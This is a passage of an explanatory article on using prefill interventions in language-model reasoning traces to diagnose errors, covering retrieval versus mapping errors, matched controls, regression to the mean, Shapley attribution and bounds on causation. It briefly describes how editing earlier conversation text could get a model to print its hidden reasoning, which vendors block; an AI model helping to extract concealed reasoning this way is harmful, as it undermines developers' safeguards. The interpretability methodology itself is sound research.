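# Using prefill interventions on reasoning traces to attribute language model errors

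## Reasoning traces, prefills and the errors they are used to diagnose

In a prefill intervention, an experimenter writes the opening of a large language model's reply, or of the reasoning that comes before the reply, and lets the model continue from there. Researchers use these interventions to find out why a model got a question wrong. Suppose a model fails a question, then answers it correctly when its reasoning opens with a certain fact, while a similar opening without the fact doesn't help. The error then probably came from the step that should have produced the fact.

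The method relies on most current models reasoning in writing before they answer. The text a model generates before its final answer is called its reasoning trace, or "chain of thought" in many papers. Reading the trace to find the cause of an error is often misleading, though it is a natural place to start because the trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. The way the model generates this text helps explain why.

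### Token by token

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the whole sequence so far as input and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the reply is therefore a product:

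$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

To the right of the bar stand the earlier tokens, and nothing about where they came from. If an experimenter types the first thirty tokens of the reply, the model computes the thirty-first just as it would have after generating the same thirty itself. A stated fact makes continuations that build on it more probable, and a wrong step does the same for its consequences. (Wording can still give an insertion away: Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some models can tell that a passage in their own turn is not theirs.)

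There are two common ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so in principle the same prompt gives the same reply. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. A temperature below 1 makes the likely tokens more likely, and nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold.

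When answers are sampled, a model has a success rate on a question, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model "can" answer it. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that gets a question right one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks something it needs, and one right answer after a prefill is weak evidence that the prefill supplied it. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but it produces only one path, which may depend on a near-tie between two tokens in the first sentence.

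### Where a prefix can go

A chat model receives a conversation as one long string, formatted by a chat template that was fixed before training. The template places markers before and after the user's question, then a marker that opens the model's turn. In a reasoning model, this is usually followed by a marker that opens a thinking section, the trace, a closing marker, the answer, and a marker that ends the turn. Normally the software writes everything up to the start of the model's turn and the model writes the rest. With a prefill, the software also writes the beginning of the model's turn, and the model continues from there.

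In the simplest case, the developer supplies the first characters of the answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for an earlier generation of models, recommended this for keeping Claude to a format such as JSON. DeepSeek's *chat prefix completion* guide has an example in which the prefix is only the opening of a Python code block, which almost forces the model to write Python.

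A prefix used for diagnosis has substantive content. For example, a model might be asked what time it is in London when it is noon in New York on 20 March 2026. An experimenter can put text in three places.

| Place | What the experimenter writes | What the model still writes |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the thinking | "In March, American and British clocks change on different dates." | The rest of the reasoning, and the answer |
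| Middle of a trace | The model's own trace up to some sentence, with that sentence corrected or replaced | The reasoning from that sentence on, and the answer |
| Start of the answer | A finished or empty thinking section, then "In London it is" | The rest of the answer |

How the inserted text ends matters. Wang and colleagues ended their inserted reasoning mid-sentence, so that the model had to continue reasoning before it could answer. For the answer itself, they wrote roughly the first 25 words and also stopped mid-sentence. They also tried a more drastic variant, in which they inserted a whole earlier turn that the model never produced, followed by a new user message.

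Engineers who run language models use "prefill" differently, to mean the first phase of serving a request, in which the hardware processes all the prompt's tokens together before it starts generating new ones. The two senses are easy to confuse because the text an experimenter inserts is among the tokens the hardware processes in that phase. In error attribution, "prefill" always means the inserted text.

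### Two ways to get London wrong

The correct answer to the question about London is 4 p.m. London is usually five hours ahead of New York, but in 2026 American clocks went forward on 8 March and British clocks on 29 March, so the gap was four hours for the three weeks in between.

A model may answer 5 p.m. because its trace takes the usual five hours and never mentions the clock change. This is a retrieval error: the model did not bring up the fact, rule or passage that the question needed. Another model may write in its trace that New York has already changed its clocks and London has not, conclude that the gap must have grown to six hours, and answer 6 p.m. It had the right fact and attached it to the question the wrong way round. That is a mapping error, a wrong answer that arises although the needed material was there. The wrong answer alone does not tell the two apart. A trace that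 mentions the clock change and then adds five hours anyway also ends at 5 p.m., and it belongs with the mapping errors. (There are other ways to fail, of course. A model can misread the date or slip in the addition.)

The distinction comes from cognitive science research on analogy. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) reviews this work and finds that accounts differ on which processes make up analogical reasoning but always include retrieval and mapping. Its running example compares the solar system with the atom, a comparison familiar from Dedre Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory. Given a planet and the sun, retrieval searches memory for another pair in which one thing revolves around the other, and might find an electron and a nucleus, or a satellite and the Earth. Mapping then aligns the planet with the electron and the sun with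 the nucleus.

Retrieval is hard for people because the useful case may share nothing on the surface with the case at hand, and human memory relies on surface similarity even though people prefer analogies based on shared relations. The London question poses a similar difficulty, since nothing in a question about noon in New York points to the dates of clock changes. Petersen and colleagues also note that retrieval is unnecessary when the relevant example is given at the start, which is roughly what an experimenter does by writing a fact into the trace.

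Work on language models uses the terms more loosely than this, since what has to be retrieved is often a plain fact and not a comparable case. A more serious concern is that, in the analogy literature, retrieval and mapping can overlap and depend on each other, and how somebody has stored a case affects whether they can find it. For example, a person who has stored the solar system as a case of gravity may not think of the atom. The separation between retrieval and mapping is therefore partly an assumption, and it also depends on how the experimenter phrases the supplied fact. The model has to do all of the mapping if it is given "The clocks change on different dates", but most of the mapping is already done if it is given "The gap is four hours this week".

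### Why reading the trace does not settle the cause

The 5 p.m. trace omits the clock change, but that does not show that including it would have helped. Given the fact, the same model might have widened the gap to six hours. A trace shows at most the first error on the path the model took, and gives no evidence of what would have happened on another.

An error in a reasoning trace may not explain the error in the output. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) used a language model to check the traces that two small reasoning models wrote while translating from English. A typical flagged error would be reading "bug" as a living organism in a sentence about a crashed system. The checker flagged at least one error in 73% of 700 traces from one of the models, Qwen3-8B. Bilingual annotators then reviewed a sample. For Urdu, they confirmed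 93% of the flagged errors, and 28 of the 30 translations had a serious mistake in meaning. A reader looking for the cause of these mistakes would have found a candidate in almost every trace, yet the annotators saw only 41% of the trace errors reflected in the translation. For Spanish the figure was 84%, but the annotators confirmed only half of the flagged errors, and 24 of the 30 translations were fine. When Bao and Carpuat made small corrections to the faulty traces and had the models translate again, translation quality barely changed.

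A model can also write a valid trace and then give a wrong answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) studies models that write out the steps of A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, before they give a route through a maze. It reports a non-trivial share of failures in which the trace follows every rule of the algorithm but the final route contradicts the trace. Reading such a trace cannot reveal the mistake, because the mistake is not in it. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a study of counting, several models wrote the same template of reasoning whether the list was short enough for them to count correctly or a few dozen items too long.

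Instead of reading a trace, researchers can change it and see whether the answer changes. The best-known early example is *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether the reasoning a model writes influences its answer. They pointed out that although the reasoning comes first, the answer may already have been certain before the model wrote any of it. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from eight tests and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, at temperature 0.8 and nucleus threshold 0.95. In one experiment they cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. In another they replaced one sentence with a version that contained a mistake and let the model continue the reasoning from there.

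One of their examples concerns an invented people. Of these, 30% own a television, and 24% of the owners have at least four; what share of the whole people has at least four? The model's own chain multiplied the two and got 7.2%, which is correct. With 24% altered to 20% in the second sentence, the model went on to compute 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The mistake had plainly gone through to the answer. (The example also shows how coarse an instrument multiple choice can be. The correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6% than the one the model picked, so a model that took the nearest option would have appeared immune to the mistake.)

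The influence of the reasoning varied widely across the eight tests. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. This matters for error diagnosis because a flaw in the trace is unlikely to explain a wrong answer that hardly depends on the trace. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues attribute this to larger models being able to answer without the reasoning.

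It is unclear how far these figures carry over to current models. The 2023 chains averaged four sentences, whereas Qwen3-8B wrote about 39 per translation in Bao and Carpuat's data. Researchers still use the tests, with adjustments. Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole chains with strings of dots to see whether extra tokens alone improve accuracy, and found that they did not. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the chain with a single set of three dots and counts the original chain as faithful if the model's answer changes.

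Lanham and colleagues were already using mid-trace prefills when they had a model continue from an altered sentence in its reasoning. They introduced errors to see whether the answer would get worse, whereas attributing an error involves starting from a wrong answer and adding one correct element to see whether the answer becomes correct.

### Who can write into the reasoning section

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, controls the entire token sequence and can put a prefix anywhere in it. Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss are both open-weight models. The gpt-oss template has an "analysis" channel for the reasoning and a "final" channel for the answer, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can access the raw reasoning text. DeepSeek's service is unusually permissive for a hosted one. Its *Chat Completions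 API* reference describes a test feature that forces the start of the answer and a field that takes reasoning text for the model to continue.

The large American vendors restrict such interventions. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, Claude models from version 4.6 on reject any prefilled reply, and earlier ones reject it while thinking is on. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms the restriction for the newest pair. Outsiders also cannot read the raw trace. They get at most a summary written by a different model, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that they must send back unaltered. Current Claude models reject any temperature but the default, which rules out greedy decoding. On the newest models, a thinking block can stay in use only if the conversation before it is unchanged. Anthropic's *Preserved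 thinking* explains that users could otherwise edit the earlier text to get Claude to print its hidden reasoning, then use that reasoning to train a rival model.

OpenAI likewise keeps the reasoning of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, in encrypted items and does not return the text. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted signature with an optional summary. In all three cases, an outside researcher has no original trace to cut or repair.

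Some closed models accept a prefilled answer but no prefilled reasoning. Wang and colleagues partly worked around this by switching the reasoning off and opening a thinking section inside the visible reply. The model then continues text that looks like its reasoning but is in the answer's position. It is an open question whether errors arise there in the same way as in the model's actual reasoning.

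## What a comparison of two prefixes can establish

To measure how much a missing ingredient matters, an experimenter has the model retry a list of failed questions from a forced prefix, which contains the ingredient. In a separate run, the model continues from a matched control prefix, which resembles the forced one in length and form but lacks the ingredient. The recovery rate is the share of originally wrong answers that become right. With $R_F$ for the rate under the forced prefix and $R_C$ for the rate under the control, the effect of the ingredient is the difference:

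$$\text{effect} = R_F - R_C$$

The experimenter subtracts $R_C$ because a prefix changes more than the information available to the model. It also lengthens the reasoning and replaces the opening the model would have written, and either change can alter the answer. A well-matched control has the same side effects, so they cancel in the subtraction, but such a control is hard to build.

### A worked example

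Suppose a model has failed 200 questions, and an experimenter reruns all 200 under four conditions. In the London case, the fact would be "In March, American and British clocks change on different dates." The link between the fact and the question would be "When New York has changed its clocks and London has not, the gap shrinks by an hour."

| Condition | Questions recovered | Recovery rate | Gain over the row above |
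|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun, no prefix | 24 | 12% | |
| Control prefix | 36 | 18% | 6 points |
| Fact | 116 | 58% | 40 points |
| Fact and link | 180 | 90% | 32 points |

With the fact in the prefill, 58% of the 200 originally wrong answers become correct, but 18% do so without it. The fact's content therefore accounts for 40 percentage points, which is evidence of retrieval errors. Adding the link corrects another 32%, which is evidence of mapping errors. The last 10% stay wrong even with both, perhaps because the model misread the question or made an arithmetic error.

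### Why failed questions recover by themselves

The 12% in the first row occurs without any prefix, because when a model samples its answers, some of its failures are chance misses on questions it often gets right.

Suppose the full test contained 152 questions that the model never gets right, 96 that it gets right half the time, and others that it always gets right. On the first pass it misses the 152 and about 48 of the 96, for about 200 failures. On a second pass it gets about 24 of those 48 right, but it also misses about 24 of the 48 it got right the first time, so it has not improved. An experimenter who reruns only the failures counts the new correct answers without seeing the new errors. This is regression to the mean, which also makes patients who join a medical trial at their sickest look better at the next visit, whatever the treatment.

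One remedy is to keep only the questions that the model has missed three times in a row. In this example, that leaves 164 failures, including 12 of the 96 questions that the model gets right half the time, and a plain rerun then recovers under 4% of them. But the remaining questions are harder than the ones the model ordinarily fails, so the results may not apply to its ordinary failures.

Leaving out the rerun can reverse a conclusion. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested small code models on retrying programs that had failed their tests, either from the original request alone or with the failed program and test output added. Verma put this material in the prompt, but the logic is the same as for a prefill. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, failed 164 of 378 tasks on its first attempt. With up to eight retries that included the test output, it solved about 28%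 of those, which raised its overall score by 12.2 points. With the same number of plain retries, it solved about 42%, so the feedback lowered its overall score by 6.1 points compared with plain retries. Showing the failed program with only a notice that it was wrong worked exactly as well as showing it with the real test output.

A plain rerun under greedy decoding corrects none of the model's errors, as Verma also found, so we need the control prefix to measure how often just changing the opening leads the model to reason differently.

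Even a retry message can carry information. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of hints for small models, replaced the hint with a notice that the previous answer was incorrect and a request to answer again. The gains were small and inconsistent, but the paper points out that when a question has two options, such a notice practically reveals the answer.

The formula $R_F - R_C$ already removes the luck of a second try, because both runs get one. The plain rerun is still needed to check whether the control prefix itself affects recovery. Suppose the control prefix had recovered only 5%, against 12% for the plain rerun. The control prefix would then be lowering recovery, and subtracting its rate would overstate the fact's effect by 7 points. *TopoBench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles, includes a check of this kind. It gives a model roughly the first 15% of a correct solution, with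 no error inserted, and compares the results with ordinary runs. The prefix produced no systematic shift in accuracy.

A control can also show that the supposed ingredient contributed little to a gain that would otherwise be credited to it. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that carries out household tasks in a text simulation. They sometimes gave it an outdated description of its surroundings and later had it look again. Looking again raised success by 13.4 points. When they hid what the second look returned, success still rose by 10.5 points, and eight of the ten tasks rescued by the full version were also rescued by the version without content.

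### Dividing the credit between fact and link

In the worked example, the fact came before the link. Now add a run that supplies only the link, and suppose it recovers 45%. Counted in this order, the link is worth 27 points (45 minus 18) and the fact is worth 45 (90 minus 45). The total is 72 points either way, but the division has changed:

| Order | Fact | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Fact first | 40 | 32 |
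| Link first | 45 | 27 |
| Average of the two orders | 42.5 | 29.5 |

The two orders give different results because the fact and the link interact. Together they recover 5 points more than the sum of their separate effects. Neither order is the correct one. Adding the fact recovers 40 points for the model as it stands, and would recover 45 if the model already had the link. The link might help by itself because a sentence about one city changing its clocks before the other is a strong hint to check the dates.

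The average in the last row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could be added. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used it in a real prefix test in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, mathematics problems in ten languages. One intervention started the reasoning with a correct English translation of the problem. The other took the answer from the reasoning trace instead of the final reply, in case the model reached the right answer but misreported it in the reply.

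On the easiest set, accuracy was 29.3% in Swahili and 96.5% in English. Swahili accuracy rose to 88.0% with the translation, to 31.7% with the answer taken from the trace, and to 90.1% with both. The Shapley values are 58.6 points for understanding the question and 2.3 for writing up the answer. The order hardly matters here, since the translation adds 58.7 points when it comes first and 58.4 when it comes second. Kang and colleagues attributed the remaining 6.4 points of the gap to reasoning, although no intervention tested reasoning directly.

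The experiment compared a prefix containing the English translation of the question with no prefix, not with a matched control. The English results partly make up for this, because for an English problem the same prefix only repeats the question. On the hardest set, accuracy rose from 28.8% to 50.4% in Swahili but only from 53.9% to 54.9% in English, so the form of the prefix explains little of the gain. The experiment also included all the questions, not just the failed ones, which avoids regression to the mean.

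In other cases, the measured effect of an intervention can depend almost entirely on the order in which interventions are added. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, added an 18-word instruction to answer with the shortest possible phrase, which raised one model's score on a reading test by 66.2 points. When the surrounding software already imposed an answer format and returned errors to the model, the same instruction added 2.2 points. The gain from fixing the format was credited to whichever intervention was added first.

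An average can hide such cases. For example, if the fact alone and the link alone each recover 18%, the same as the control, and both together recover 90%, then each adds nothing when it comes first and 72 points when it comes second. The Shapley value averages these and gives each 36 points, which divides the credit fairly but hides the fact that neither has any effect alone. It seems better to report all four recovery rates, with the average as a supplement.

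### How many questions the fact corrected

The 40-point effect is a net figure. It does not mean that the fact corrected exactly 40% of the questions, since some questions might come right with the control and go wrong with the fact. Both columns below fit the recovery rates of 58% and 18%:

| Outcome | Fact corrects all that the control corrects | Fact and control correct different questions |
|---|---|---|
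| Right with both | 36 | 0 |
| Right only with the fact | 80 | 116 |
| Right only with the control | 0 | 36 |
| Wrong with both | 84 | 48 |

The share of questions that the fact corrects and the control does not could therefore be anything from 40% (80 questions) to 58% (116 questions). Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general limits, which in this notation are:

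$$\max(0,\ R_F - R_C)\ \le\ P(\text{right with fact, wrong with control})\ \le\ \min(R_F,\ 1 - R_C)$$

They also proved that these limits are as tight as the two rates allow, so more data would not help. Even with a million questions, when the experimenter would know the 58% and the 18% almost exactly, both columns would still fit those rates.

The share is exactly 40% if we also assume that the fact never turns a right answer into a wrong one, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Interventions that help on average can still cause some runs to fail, so this assumption may not hold even for a true and relevant fact, where it seems reasonable. In the household tasks, Xiao and colleagues compared paired continuations of 106 runs with outdated information. Looking again made 17 runs succeed that would have failed and 10 fail that would have succeeded, for an average gain of 6.6 percentage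 points.

The limits also tighten as a prefix gets closer to always working. With fact and link together (90% against 18%), the limits are 72% and 82%. If the prefix worked 100% of the time, they would meet. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to measure which steps of a trace matter. It starts from a trace that leads to the right answer and assumes the trace always would. The share of failures after a step is replaced then gives the quantity to be measured.

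With greedy decoding, the experimenter can run each question under both prefixes and count how many fall into each row of the table. With sampled answers, chance also affects these counts. A question with a 50% success rate under both prefixes will be answered correctly only with the fact a quarter of the time, even though the fact makes no difference. Repeated sampling gives a success rate for each question under each prefix, which narrows the limits on how often the fact turns a wrong answer into a right one a good deal. If a question's success rate is 10% with the control and 90% with the fact, those limits are 80% and 90%.

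Closing the remaining gap requires using the same random numbers in both runs. A program can sample a token by adding a random number $U_i$ to each candidate's log probability and picking the largest total, $\arg\max_i(\log p_i + U_i)$, where the $U_i$ come from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) keeps these numbers from the original run and reuses them after a change to the text, which gives one definite answer to what would have happened in each run. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) applies the same idea to comparisons between models. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers suitable random numbers from existing text. The answer depends on the sampling scheme. Other schemes give each token the same probability as this one does but pair the two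 runs differently, and the model's probabilities give no reason to prefer one scheme. For most error diagnosis, the two success rates per question are probably enough.

### How precise the difference is

With 200 questions in each run, and treating the runs as separate samples, the 95% interval around the 40-point effect extends this far on either side:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times 0.42}{200}+\frac{0.18\times 0.82}{200}}\approx 0.087$$

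That is about 9 points either way, or roughly 31 to 49. The 6-point difference between the control and the plain rerun has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Both runs use the same questions, so they are not independent samples. A paired analysis takes the difference on each question, which largely cancels variation in difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this as a free gain in precision when scores correlate positively. The margin of error shrinks to 6.8 points in the left-hand column of the table above, where the fact corrects everything the control corrects, but grows to 10.7 in the right-hand column. Pairing narrows the interval in this example if fewer than about 15 questions are answered correctly only with the control. The greater benefit of pairing may be that it fills in the table.

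Drawing several samples per question reduces the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to sampling answers from noise due to the choice of questions, and finds that the sampling noise is usually larger in paired comparisons of models. On a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired analysis can detect a difference between two models that score near 50% only if the difference is at least about 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and pairing with averaged samples lowers it to between 2 and 4.

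*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against textbook intervals like this one when there are fewer than a few hundred questions, so 200 is borderline. Verma instead used McNemar's exact test, which takes only the questions whose outcome differs between the two runs and tests whether they split more unevenly than chance would explain. Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If all 200 depend on the same 20 facts, the experimenter needs a wider interval that accounts for the grouping.

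### What recovery leaves open

Even a precise effect shows only that the fact was enough to correct the answer in the altered context. The original answer may have been wrong for another reason. A model might misread 20 March as 20 May, when London really is five hours ahead, and answer 5 p.m. A prefix that opens with "In March" would put the month right. The model would then answer 4 p.m., and the experimenter would record a retrieval error, though the model's memory of clock changes was fine. (A control that also mentions March would catch this.)

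A different fact might also have worked. If the prefix states that New York is four hours behind Universal Time on 20 March, a model that knows London keeps Universal Time until late March can get to 4 p.m. without thinking about when the clocks change. Both facts would pass the test, but they would suggest different explanations of what the model was missing.

The same problem arises in activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying values from a successful run into a failing one shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows what is necessary to maintain it. In one of their two example circuits, the output needs both A and B, so if both are faulty, repairing A alone does not restore it. In the other, either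 A or B is enough, so repairing one restores the output, but breaking one in a working circuit leaves it intact.

A forced prefix is a test of restoring, so it has the same limitation as the test on the first circuit. When the model lacks two things it needs to answer a question, supplying one leaves the answer wrong, which doesn't show that the model already had the one supplied. In the worked example, 84 questions stay wrong when the prefix supplies the fact, but the model answers at least 64 of them correctly when the link is added. The fact may have been missing in those 64 too. This doesn't seem rare. In 59.7% of comparisons in the study by Jin and colleagues, no single action they tried turned the failure into a success. A prefix can also fail because the model ignores it or because the experimenter worded it badly.

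Yu and colleagues define both directions for reasoning traces. For a question with correct answer $y$, let $S$ be a trace that the experimenter supplies, and let $S'$ be a trace in which one step has been corrupted and the model has rewritten the rest. In simplified notation:

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(A_{do(S)} = y \mid A \neq y) \qquad \text{necessity} = P(A_{do(S')} \neq y \mid A = y)$$

The subscript $do(S)$ means that the experimenter forced $S$ into place. Sufficiency, like a recovery rate, is measured on runs where the model answered wrongly, while necessity is measured on runs where it answered correctly. A recovery rate of 58% therefore doesn't estimate how often the model would fail if it lost the fact. Sufficiency and necessity can differ greatly when information is redundant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised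 model that a component can be sufficient to flip a decision even though removing any single component changes nothing, because the others carry the same information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for agreement between several kinds of intervention, including restoring parts, removing them, and patching unrelated ones as a control. For prefixes, this would mean supplying the fact where the model failed and also removing it from traces where the model succeeded.

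### Formal models of the test

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, sets out where in the generation process an experimenter can intervene. The analysis models inference as a machine with seven tapes, each of which holds one kind of information:

- the raw input
- the history of tokens
- the rules for turning text into tokens and back
- the model's parameters
- its temporary internal values
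- the scores for the next token and the choice made from them
- the displayed text

An intervention changes one part of the process and lets the rest run. A prefill changes the token history. Editing the displayed text would not affect the output, because the model never reads that text. Changing the decoding method while keeping the token scores fixed tests whether the error arose in the choice of token, which is roughly what happened with the questions the model got right on a plain rerun.

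Boman calls a system sensitive to an intervention $I_j$ on tape $j$ if the intervention changes the expected error:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}[\text{error}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{error under } I_j] \neq 0$$

The average covers all questions, including those the model got right. A plain rerun has a $\Delta$ of zero because the failures that recover balance the successes that fail the second time, so regression to the mean disappears. The average also counts harm to right answers. Suppose the 200 failures came from a test of 500 questions, and the fact prefix corrected 116 of them but spoiled 30 of the 300 right answers. The error rate would fall by about 17 points, far less than the recovery rate of 58% suggests. But the average is less informative about why the failures happened, so the recovery rate is worth computing too.

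Boman stresses that a positive $\Delta$ does not identify a unique root cause, because an early change alters everything after it. Boman also proposes comparing a direct answer with four kinds of trace: one the model wrote, a correct one, a slightly corrupted one, and an irrelevant one of the same length. The analysis reports no experimental results.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, model the inside of a single trace. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the question, reasoning and answer into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time and measures how the log probability of every later unit changes. It then fits a linear equation for each unit $y_t$ in the model's output:

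$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, \mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is absent, $x_s$ is a unit of the question, and $y_\tau$ is an earlier unit of the output. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ estimate how much each earlier unit supports the later one. The model doesn't have to generate anything new, so estimating them takes only about one pass through the model per unit.

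To check the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the units ranked most important and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. They tested four open-weight models on five sets of questions. Removing the units AttriCoT ranked highest nearly always caused a larger fall than removing those ranked highest by the closest earlier method, and a much larger fall than removing those ranked highest by a language model asked to judge importance. The one exception was for one model on a set of logic puzzles, where the earlier method's rankings caused a slightly larger fall.

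AttriCoT can show which sentences supported a wrong answer, but it is poorly suited to finding retrieval errors. A fact the model never mentioned is not a unit in the trace, so it has no coefficient. The method could flag the sentence that assumes a five-hour gap, but testing whether mentioning the clock change would have corrected that assumption still requires a prefix. Removing one unit at a time also understates the influence of redundant units. If a trace states the five-hour gap twice, deleting either sentence may change little. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations and single removals are limitations.

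Similar models exist for agents, which alternate between reasoning and actions such as searching a database. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats redrawing a step from the same model as the null intervention, much like the plain rerun. Redrawing a step also redraws every later one, so an early, irrelevant step can seem to matter. Shah therefore attributes the error to the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference.

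*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a more lenient criterion, holding a step responsible if any one of several replacements leads to success. This brings back the problem of lucky retries. If the later steps involve sampling, a run with a 12% chance of recovering on any attempt has a 47% chance of recovering at least once in five attempts, whatever the replacements contain.

Agents also make it harder to start both runs from the same point. For a question answered in text, the experimenter only has to reproduce the tokens. With an agent, the experimenter also has to restore any files it changed and any results it received from tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should measure how accurately they have restored the original state. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes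 failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a model. Five copies restored from each state always behaved identically to one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and including it removed every discrepancy. If a copy departs from the original run, two prefixes tested from it can still be compared with each other, but neither continues the run that failed.

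## Supplying a fact or the start of an answer to test for retrieval errors

In the London example, an experimenter can supply the missing fact without giving away the answer, but in many factual questions the missing fact is the answer. For example, if a model fails to say which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club in Manchester, the missing fact is that the band was Oasis. A prefix containing that fact will produce the right answer whether or not the model ever learned it, so the recovery is not evidence about retrieval.

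A wrong answer is a retrieval error only if the model learned the fact. To distinguish failed retrieval from missing knowledge, researchers supply a hint instead of the full fact. They have tried the text that normally surrounds the fact, the first token of the answer, and other facts on the same topic.

### Which facts a model has stored

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They call a fact encoded if a model can reproduce it in the kind of text the model probably learned it from. For example, to test a fact about the Scottish band Love and Money, they give the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where three named musicians form the band "along with bassist", and the model has to continue with "Bobby Paterson". A second version of the test ends the passage with a direct question. The passage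 is part of the prompt, but it works much like a prefix that supplies the context of a fact without the fact itself. The models respond without thinking, because with thinking they might work out the answer rather than recall it.

To test whether a model knows the fact, Calderon and colleagues drop the passage and ask four questions. Two ask for the bassist, and two are reversed and ask for the band. The model answers every question eight times at temperature 1. If $g(q)$ is the share of gradable answers to question $q$ that are right, $E_f$ the two encoding tests for a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ the four questions, then:

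$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

Combining the two tests, with and without thinking, gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
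| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26–34% of them. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11–12%. This suggests that most of their errors on such questions are retrieval errors, at least for facts prominent enough to be in Wikipedia. Smaller models had failed to encode more of the facts, with 85% missing from the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 23% from the 27-billion version.

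Part of the gap between encoded and known facts follows from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model that passed each test with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, would encode 99% of the facts and know 66%, even if storage and recall did not differ. Real results on four questions about one fact are surely correlated, so the definitions explain less of the gap than this example suggests. GPT-5 also failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded, so the gap does not come only from the reversed questions.

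The effect of thinking is better evidence. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, against at most 20% of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one of several is more often right, but greater variety would not make the models more consistently right, as they also became. Thinking might let a model infer the answer, for example from knowing that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk put on new bands there. Or it might help the model retrieve what it has stored. Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval because the questions need only one fact, though they admit that a model without the fact probably also lacks the related facts needed to infer it.

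Near misses may also explain part of the difference. Encoded facts that fail the test probably include more of them, such as facts with three of four questions answered correctly, and some would pass on a second try anyway. A plain rerun would show how many.

### The first token of the answer

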